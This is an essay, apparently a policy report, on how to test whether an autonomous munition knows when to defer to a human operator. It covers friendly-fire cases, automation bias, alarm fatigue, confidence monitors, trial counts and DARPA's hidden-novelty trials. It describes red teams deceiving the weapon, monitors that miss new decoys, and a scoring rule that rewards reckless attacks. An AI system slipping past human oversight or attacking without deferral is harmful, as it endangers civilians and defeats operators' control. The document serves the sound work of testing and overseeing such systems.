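In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to a carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces.

The ship's IFF and Link 16 data network had been failing for weeks, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Navy investigators blamed crew distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF was down.

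This is the clearest case for a machine that reports its own condition. An on-screen alert telling the person about to authorize a launch that the IFF had failed would have addressed a known cause of the mistake, without needing a novelty detector or an estimate of success. The directive's clause on feedback about system status already suggests such an alert.

An alert would not have fixed everything. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup", crew members willing to challenge a bad decision. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. After the first report of friendly fire, the officer responsible for the battle watch let almost five minutes pass without ordering a halt. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy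 blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators also found that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology, but they placed most of the blame on the captain.

Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 cannot yet serve as evidence. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three F-15s in March to Kuwaiti air defenses but does not explain the mistake, and searches of public sources found no later finding. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the investigation was still open two days later.

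### Experiments on automation bias

People make such mistakes without automation too. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, looked at them and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. They shot down both, killing 26 people. A munition's judgment should therefore be compared with that of a real operator, who may also misidentify a vehicle in plain view.

Automation bias, or relying on a machine too much, can add to these errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so, and could change their answers.

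In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave operators more likely to defer to the machine than no course would. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it did not show how army training would change a person's reliance on AI.

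A later experiment had more favorable results for the military. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public and had better calibrated views of AI. The paper describes these results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

That weakens the argument that soldiers will follow any machine. But the Patriot crews worked at night in a combat zone, and they had been taught to trust the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* itself distinguishes an operator's bias from bad decisions higher in the organization, and suggests studying those decisions with teams. A well-calibrated operator may still fire if doctrine requires trust and the display shows a missile one minute away.

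### Reports of a robot's own competence

Israelsen and colleagues explain that an operator may misjudge a machine even after watching it work, because people infer each other's abilities from a few examples, but machines succeed and fail in different ways than people do. Someone who correctly identifies twenty armored vehicles in summer can probably recognize them in snow, but a munition that does the same in summer may not. Without a report of the munition's limits, operators may rely on it too much in some conditions and too little in others.

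There is some evidence that such reports help. In a 2022 online study, Nicholas Conlon, Daniel Szafir and Nisar Ahmed asked people to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch between steering it themselves and letting it navigate. When the robot reported its chance of success beforehand, participants' reliance on it matched its ability more closely, and the human-robot teams performed better.

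The evidence is weaker for reports that change during a mission. Conlon and colleagues expected these reports to improve operators' decisions and reduce their workload, but their 2023 experiments had no human participants, and they named a study with people as the next step. In the later laboratory demonstrations, a researcher acted as supervisor, so they are weak evidence of how a tired operator with no stake in the method would perform.

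Knowing when to trust the system may not be enough either. In a 2020 study, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy showed people an AI system's predictions about strangers' incomes. Displaying the system's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make the decisions they made with its help more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge that can make up for the system's errors. An operator who sees only the munition's blurred picture may correctly distrust the answer "target" and still be unable to tell a harvester from an armored vehicle. A second camera angle or a report from another drone would probably help more than a better confidence display.

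### Too many questions

Hospitals have long dealt with machines that sound too many alarms. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked by hand, 89 percent were false. Nurses who hear that many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one or turn down the volume, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

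An operator who controls several weapons also has to divide their attention among them. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation where each person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly with 16 missiles. They proposed that performance declines once an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time.

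The earlier example of 20 munitions would slightly exceed that limit, because its 59 alarms would occupy the operator for about 74 percent of the flight. If alarms arrive at random and each takes 30 seconds to handle, the average wait before the operator starts on one is about 42 seconds. With 10 munitions, the average wait falls to about 9 seconds. Limiting the number of munitions per operator may therefore improve the handover more than a faster interface would.

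### When the munition doesn't ask

If a munition usually prompts its operator when its confidence is low, the operator has good reason to relax when no prompt comes. Psychologists call this reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alarm, and distinguish it from compliance, which is acting on an alarm. Relying on a munition's confidence monitor in this way can be reasonable in familiar conditions but dangerous in new ones.

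Suppose the munition identifies something as a target 1,000 times and is wrong 50 times, and that an operator who watches every attack stops half of the mistakes. Assume also that the operator answers every question from the munition correctly.

| Situation | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| No monitor; operator watches every attack | 25 |
| Monitor flags 40 of the 50 mistakes; operator checks only those it flags | 10 |
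| New decoys, and monitor flags only 5 of the 50; operator checks only those it flags | 45 |
| Same decoys and monitor; operator still watches every attack | 22 or 23 |

In familiar conditions, the monitor cuts wrong attacks by more than half, even though the operator has stopped watching the cases that don't prompt a question. Against the new decoys, not watching those cases leads to almost twice as many wrong attacks as having no monitor. The operator receives few questions and may assume that everything is going well.

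Hawley describes the same habit with highly automated systems, where crews skip checks after long periods of success. An army can counter this habit by including mistakes that the monitor misses in training exercises, and by telling operators which conditions the monitor has never encountered. It could also require operators to inspect a random share of the attacks that the munition proposes and the monitor does not flag. But each inspection uses some of the time that the monitor was supposed to save, so an army that buys the monitor mainly to assign more munitions to each operator will be tempted to drop the inspections.

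### Nominal or real control

Hawley gives the strongest grounds for saying that a hurried operator has control in name only. In his experience, officials considered the requirement for human control met if "a warm body" was at the console. He argues that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added oversight of engagements. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

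Nominal control can also lead to the wrong person being blamed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, although Hawley thought the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces military accidents to how armed forces develop and buy software. One of his cases is the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

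The case for better interfaces and training is stronger for deferral than for the kind of supervision that failed with Patriot. The Patriot crews had to spot the system's mistake themselves, whereas a munition that defers directs the operator to a particular vehicle and can show why the identification is uncertain. The operator doesn't need to stay equally alert for hours, at least for the mistakes that the monitor catches. Hawley also accepts that some organizations, such as air traffic control and nuclear submarine crews, perform very reliably in difficult conditions through long experience and constant wariness. But he found that the Army, under its personnel rules, moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

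An experienced operator with another source of information can exercise real control over a munition that has a working link and twenty minutes of flight left. An operator who is consulted late in a dive has almost no control, so designers shouldn't count that consultation as a safeguard. Between those extremes, much depends on what the weapon does if the operator doesn't answer. If the operator is too slow, a weapon that needs approval won't attack, but one that attacks unless vetoed will.

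Requiring approval can prevent a unit from firing in time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request authorization. He accepts that a mass missile attack may require a nearly autonomous defense. In that case, the most important human judgment is the commander's earlier decision about whether the sky is clear enough of friendly aircraft to switch on the automatic mode.

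## Designing a test of self-knowledge before fielding

An official deciding whether to field the munition needs to know how often it will attack the wrong object without asking anyone. The directive, the manual and the guidebooks set no limit on this. A tester could write one like this:

> In each listed kind of unfamiliar condition, at most 1 percent of trials result in the munition attacking a wrong object without deferring. In familiar conditions, the munition defers in at most 5 percent of trials.

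A munition that refused every attack would meet the 1 percent limit, and a munition with no monitor would meet the 5 percent limit. A developer can also lower either figure by moving the monitor's threshold, but this raises the other, so a supplier who quotes only one has told the official very little.

Meeting both limits is hard. In the photograph tests with look-alikes, the best detector missed 65 percent of unfamiliar images when it accepted 95 percent of familiar ones. With that detector, the munition would stay within the 1 percent limit only if its model labeled fewer than about 1 in 65 of the missed look-alikes as targets.

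A munition with no monitor could also pass if its retrained model rarely made mistakes in snow. To measure self-knowledge, testers therefore have to include conditions in which the model makes mistakes, and record the share of the cases it gets wrong in which the munition defers.

The wording needs some care too:

- A trial has to be an encounter with something that isn't a target but could pass for one. Over an empty snowfield, the munition has nothing to attack wrongly.
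- Decoys count as wrong objects, but testers should list them separately, because hitting one harms no civilian.
- A question to the operator counts as deferral only if it leaves time for an answer. If the munition asks halfway through its dive, testers should record an attack.

### How many trials

If the munition wrongly attacks with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

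p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A failure limit of 1 percent requires 299 trials without a failure, because a munition that failed in 1 percent of trials would pass all 299 slightly less than 5 percent of the time. Testing 20 separate conditions takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 trials.

One wrong attack among the 299 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 percent, and the munition fails. Even a munition with a true rate of 0.1 percent in every condition, a tenth of the permitted rate, would have only about 1 chance in 400 of completing all 5,980 trials without a wrong attack. Testers can make the test fairer to good designs by allowing a few wrong attacks, but then they need more trials.

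| Failures allowed per condition | Trials per condition | Trials for 20 conditions | Chance that the good munition passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 18% |
| 3 | 773 | 15,460 | 85% |

Before they start, testers must fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. If they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, but add 174 more whenever they see one failure, a munition with a true failure rate of 1 percent passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. If the developer repairs the fault after a failure, the repaired munition is a different one, so strictly the count of trials goes back to zero.

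Spreading 299 trials over all 20 conditions bounds only the average failure rate across them. With about 15 trials in each condition, a munition that wrongly attacks 5 percent of the time in patchy snow has a 46 percent chance of showing no failure there.

The trials also have to be independent, and 299 passes over the same harvester on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 299. If each flight has m encounters and outcomes on the same flight have a correlation of r, then n encounters are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty flights with ten encounters each, at a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 81 independent trials, so having no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3.7 percent.

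The 5 percent limit on deferrals is easier to check. In 500 familiar encounters, testers can accept up to 16 deferrals. A munition with a true deferral rate of 2 percent would pass about 97 percent of the time.

### Very low failure rates

A 1 percent limit may not be strict enough, because it would allow ten wrong attacks if an army's munitions met 1,000 look-alikes in unfamiliar conditions. Testing to a limit of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 trials without a wrong attack in each condition, or 600,000 for all 20 conditions.

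Engineers have long had this problem with flight-control software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement didn't help much. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

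Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that someone who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing should give it roughly even odds of lasting as long again. By that reasoning, a munition with 299 clean trials has about a 50 percent chance of getting through another 299. In a separate paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

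Testing is still worthwhile. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defense laboratory, showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A 1 percent limit is also very loose by aviation standards. A munition that failed on 1 percent of forty-minute flights would have low reliability on Butler and Finelli's scale. Testers can therefore support a claim of 1 percent, though nobody should expect them to support a claim of one in a million.

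### What different trials can show

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems puts the number of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces in the range of billions to trillions, and the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers would not need to try every combination if they could draw 299 encounters at random from those the munition will meet in service, because no failures in those trials would bound the average failure rate however many combinations there were. They have no way to make that draw, so they have to combine trials with different weaknesses.

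#### Withheld objects and places

Testers can keep some vehicle types and kinds of ground secret from the developer, such as beet harvesters or burnt stubble. This is the most direct check on whether the munition can handle something nobody prepared it for. It works only if these choices stay secret, and a developer who knows where the army expects to fight can guess many of them.

#### Graded degradation

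Testers can increase the snow in steps, instead of comparing bare ground with deep snow, and watch when the munition starts to defer. These results for encounters with look-alikes are invented.

| Snow cover | Would attack wrongly if it never deferred | Defers | Attacks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 15% | 25% | 6% |
| 60% | 30% | 80% | 2% |
| Full | 38% | 98% | 0.3% |

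The munition is most dangerous at 40 percent snow cover, where the model's performance has already dropped but the monitor has hardly reacted. Trials on only bare and fully covered ground would have missed this. The same approach works for smoke, blur and failing sensors, but only for conditions that testers think to vary.

The autonomy guidebook suggests letting software vary light, weather, terrain and sensor noise, which finds odd combinations that people overlook. But developers use the same technique to train models. If the developer and the testers use the same generator, test scenes meant to be unfamiliar may closely resemble the munition's training data.

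#### Simulation and live trials

Only simulation can supply tens of thousands of encounters at a reasonable cost. The autonomy guidebook recommends alternating between large simulated samples and small, realistic live ones, running the munition's actual software in the simulator, and comparing the spread of the results as well as their average.

Live trials can expose a bad simulation much more easily than they can confirm a good one. Suppose the simulated rate of wrong attacks is 0.1 percent of encounters. Three wrong attacks in 60 live encounters would be almost impossible at that rate, so they would show that the simulation is wrong. But 60 live encounters without a wrong attack are compatible with any rate up to about 4.9 percent, so anyone who approves the munition based on the simulated rate is still trusting the modelers to have represented the snow accurately.

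#### Red teams

A red team chooses the paint, plastic sheeting and decoys, and changes tactics when something works. It can find weaknesses that random trials would take years to hit. But its results aren't a failure rate, because it picks the cases most likely to cause trouble. Ten successful deceptions in twenty attempts reveal a weakness in the munition and how to exploit it, but not how often a farmer is at risk. The autonomy guidebook also warns that assumptions about an adversary's behavior may not match real threats.

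#### Silent running

The army can put the munition's camera and software on a reconnaissance drone and record what the munition would have attacked, while a human crew carries out the actual mission. This tests the software in real weather and traffic and gives a realistic deferral rate. When the software and the crew disagree, however, someone has to check the object from another angle or on the ground to find out which was right. If both mistake the same harvester for an armored vehicle, the error goes unnoticed because no disagreement prompts a check. The test also doesn't cover the munition's dives and fallbacks, because the software doesn't control the drone.

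#### Handover trials

Operators have to answer real queries on the real console, while doing other work and without knowing when a surprise is coming. Most of each shift should be uneventful, because a volunteer who knows that the day's test is about strange vehicles will be unusually alert. The main measure is how many wrong attacks still happen after the operators have answered. Testers should also cut the radio link without warning and check that the munition does what its designers promised.

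### Surprises nobody thought of

In all these designs, testers can stage only surprises that somebody has imagined. The formula for n trials holds only if the trials are a random sample, and nobody can sample at random from the surprises of a future war.

To support a claim about surprises in general, testers can at least count kinds of surprise rather than trials, because they learn far more from varying the surprise than from repeating it. Suppose the munition always fails on 10 percent of all kinds of surprise and never on the rest. Testers who run 299 trials with one kind, chosen at random, have a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If they instead run one trial with each of 59 randomly chosen kinds, that chance is 0.2 percent. If a munition made no wrong attack in 59 different surprises, testers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 5 percent, but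 only for the sort of surprises that this team tends to invent.

An independent team widens the range of surprises, because its members don't share the developer's assumptions. With two independent teams, it is also possible to estimate how many surprises both have missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. If one team lists 40 surprises, the other lists 30 and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 58, which leaves about 42. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but two groups of engineers will both think of obvious surprises such as snow. Their lists therefore overlap too much, and the true number of missing surprises is probably higher than 42.

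A log of surprises from trial flights gives another estimate, using a method from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The expected number of new kinds of surprise on the next flight is roughly the number of kinds seen on exactly one flight, divided by the number of flights. If 14 kinds have each appeared on only one of 200 flights, the army should expect something new about every 14 flights, and the munition isn't ready to fly without a link. If the figure falls to one in 500, the log already covers most of what the munition would meet in that landscape. The estimate holds for the same landscape and season, and an enemy can quickly make it useless.

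#### Stating what is untested

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The autonomy guidebook recommends breaking a broad claim into smaller ones and listing "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. For the munition, the claim might be that it rarely attacks farm machinery in snow. The evidence would be the 299 trials, and an obvious defeater is that all of them took place on the same two farms.

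*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices for software that plans and acts through a chain of steps. It concludes that the record doesn't support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that narrower claims can be supported as test methods mature. For whatever remains unknown, it recommends setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming an owner for the risk. This advice fits the munition well, even though the paper is about command software and much of it concerns systems that keep memories between missions, which the munition does not.

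An assurance case can stop a commander who reads it from mistaking "no failures in trials" for "safe in January", but it doesn't reduce the range of untested conditions. The autonomy guidebook acknowledges that judging the overall confidence in such a case is difficult, and a developer under pressure can write one that is more persuasive than its evidence justifies.

### DARPA's trials with hidden novelties

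DARPA's SAIL-ON research program, which ran from 2019 to 2023, is the largest public attempt to test how machines respond to surprises their designers could not prepare for. According to the program's description, *SAIL-ON*, current AI adapts badly to an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the program defined a novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world.

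*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. DARPA hired ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, and put a firewall between the two groups. Each trial began with normal rounds of a task, such as games of Monopoly or Angry Birds. The evaluators then changed something at a point unknown to the agent and kept the change in place. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before, so both misses and false alarms lowered the score. Evaluators also recorded how long detection took.

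Results from the Monopoly trials improved over time, though the kinds of change the evaluators introduced differed from year to year. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues built the agent that did best on most measures in an early evaluation (*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, 2021). In each trial of 100 games, the evaluators introduced one change. The table gives the share of correct detections.

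| What the evaluators changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of property or action | 40% | 47% | 48% |
| Attributes, such as rents | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Layout, such as the order of properties | 52% | 32% | 32% |

The evaluators' labels "easy" and "hard" didn't predict the results very well. Holder and colleagues concluded from the whole program that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. Weapons testers will have the same trouble showing that the surprises they devise are as hard as the enemy's.

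Another agent, in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), detected 73.8 percent of the changes and raised no false alarms. Missing a change didn't always make it win fewer games, so some of the changes may not have mattered.

By 2023 the scores were nearly perfect. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) report their agent's results on more than 60 hidden changes, over at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except in one hard category, where it scored 80 percent. It missed some changes because it never made the move that would have revealed them. For instance, one change showed up only if a player owned all the green properties, which are expensive.

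We can infer little from these figures about how a munition's camera would perform over snow. The Monopoly agent had the rules and an exact description of the board, so it could calculate what should happen next and treat any difference as a novelty. The munition has no such description of a field. The agent could also take several games to detect a change, whereas the munition has one flight and may have only one chance. Holder and colleagues report that even on simulated physics puzzles, people coped with novelty better than the agents did.

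The program's findings about testing apply better to weapons. Some agents did well after a change they hadn't detected, because their approach didn't depend on what had changed. That is one more reason to count wrong attacks and deferrals separately from alarms. Keeping the novelties secret also makes it difficult for outside reviewers to verify the results.

#### From board games to an air strike

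Researchers at a US Navy center and other organizations adapted the program's ideas to a simulated mission (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*). An AI agent flies a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store between two missile launchers. When the researchers increased the range of the enemy's missiles, the agent didn't recognize that anything was new and kept sending aircraft to be shot down. Other possible surprises listed in the paper include launchers that start to move, a decoy launcher, a nearby town, and a sensor that sends false data.

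They give a scoring scheme but no scores for agents that can handle novelty. A win earns 1 point, an aborted mission 0.5 and a failure 0. An agent therefore maximizes its average score by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent, whereas the earlier cost rule required 98 percent for the munition. Using this scheme to test a weapon would reward developers for building a reckless one. The scheme also counts every win as a detection of novelty, even if the agent won by luck.

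No armed force appears to have published results from a trial of this kind on a weapon in 2025 or 2026. The closest public evidence is the 2025 radar study by US Navy and Air Force researchers, which tested a detector rather than a weapon. Promises of testing are easier to find. Richard and colleagues note, for example, that the Department of War committed itself to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when, in June 2026, it launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents scan intelligence and offer options to commanders.

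### Reused tests and new software

A hidden test becomes weaker evidence the more often a developer can retake it. Suppose a developer submits one version after another, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and testers run 299 fresh trials on each. Every version has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so after 14 versions there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one has passed. If testers reuse the same trials and report which ones failed, the developer can also fix those cases without improving anything else.

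DARPA's evaluators dealt with this by limiting what they revealed. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), they kept a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and a secret generator, and occasionally released small sets for teams to learn from. They also expected agents not to pick up on syntactic cues, such as the way a changed game was written in code. Similarly, if simulated snow has a slightly artificial texture, a weapon's monitor may learn to detect the simulator. Weapons testers could go further by reporting only a pass or a failure for each condition, limiting the number of attempts, and replacing the trials they reveal.

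If every update required a full test of 5,980 trials, monthly updates would require 71,760 trials a year. The autonomy guidebook recommends separating critical software from the rest, so that a change to a menu doesn't trigger a full test. The recognition model, the monitor and the code that connects them to the dive are all critical.

After a small change, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings. If both make the same decision in each of 10,000 independent encounters, they probably differ in fewer than 0.03 percent of similar ones, and most of the old evidence carries over. A retrained model won't match the old one that closely, and its developer may have trained it on the recordings, so it needs new trials.

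### A sample test plan for the munition

This plan covers the summer-trained munition with a monitor, for use over farmland with and without a radio link. The 20 listed conditions include five levels of snow cover, flooded fields, burnt stubble, smoke, a dirty lens and good decoys on summer ground. The decoys belong on the list even though they look familiar in images. Trials use the final software and no live warhead.

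| Part | What testers do | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions | Simulate 773 encounters with look-alikes in each of the 20 conditions | At most 3 wrong attacks without deferral in each |
| Familiar conditions | Simulate 500 encounters with targets and farm traffic in summer | At most 16 deferrals |
| Live check | Fly the camera and computer on a recoverable aircraft over 60 separate sites in each of five conditions | Fewer than 3 wrong attack decisions per condition; otherwise the simulation for that condition doesn't count |
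| Hidden surprises | Have an independent team invent 93 different surprises and stage each one once | At most 1 wrong attack without deferral |
| Handover | Give 24 operators two-hour shifts, each with six look-alikes that the munition refers to them | At most 8 wrong approvals out of 144 |
| Lost link | Cut the link in 299 encounters that the munition would have referred to an operator | No attacks |
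| Red team | Let a team with a captured munition try to deceive it for two weeks | No pass mark; testers report every successful method |

If the system fails on few enough of the hidden surprises, the test would put its failure rate below 5 percent for surprises that team creates. The handover result would show that operators wrongly approve fewer than 10 percent of look-alikes if their answers are independent, but answers from the same person are not fully independent.

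A munition that fails under one condition can still be approved for others. Testers remove the failed condition from the approval, and commanders are not allowed to launch where they expect to meet it. The results expire after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the model, monitor or camera, if the army moves to a new region, or if the enemy fields a new decoy. One named officer decides when any of these changes has happened.

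If the munition passed every test except those with 40 percent snow cover and summer decoys, its approval might read: "This munition may be used over farmland without a radio link from May to September, where intelligence reports no decoys. In other months, or where decoys are likely, it may be used only with a working link and an operator who approves each attack. It has not been tested against an enemy who has studied the monitor for more than two weeks."
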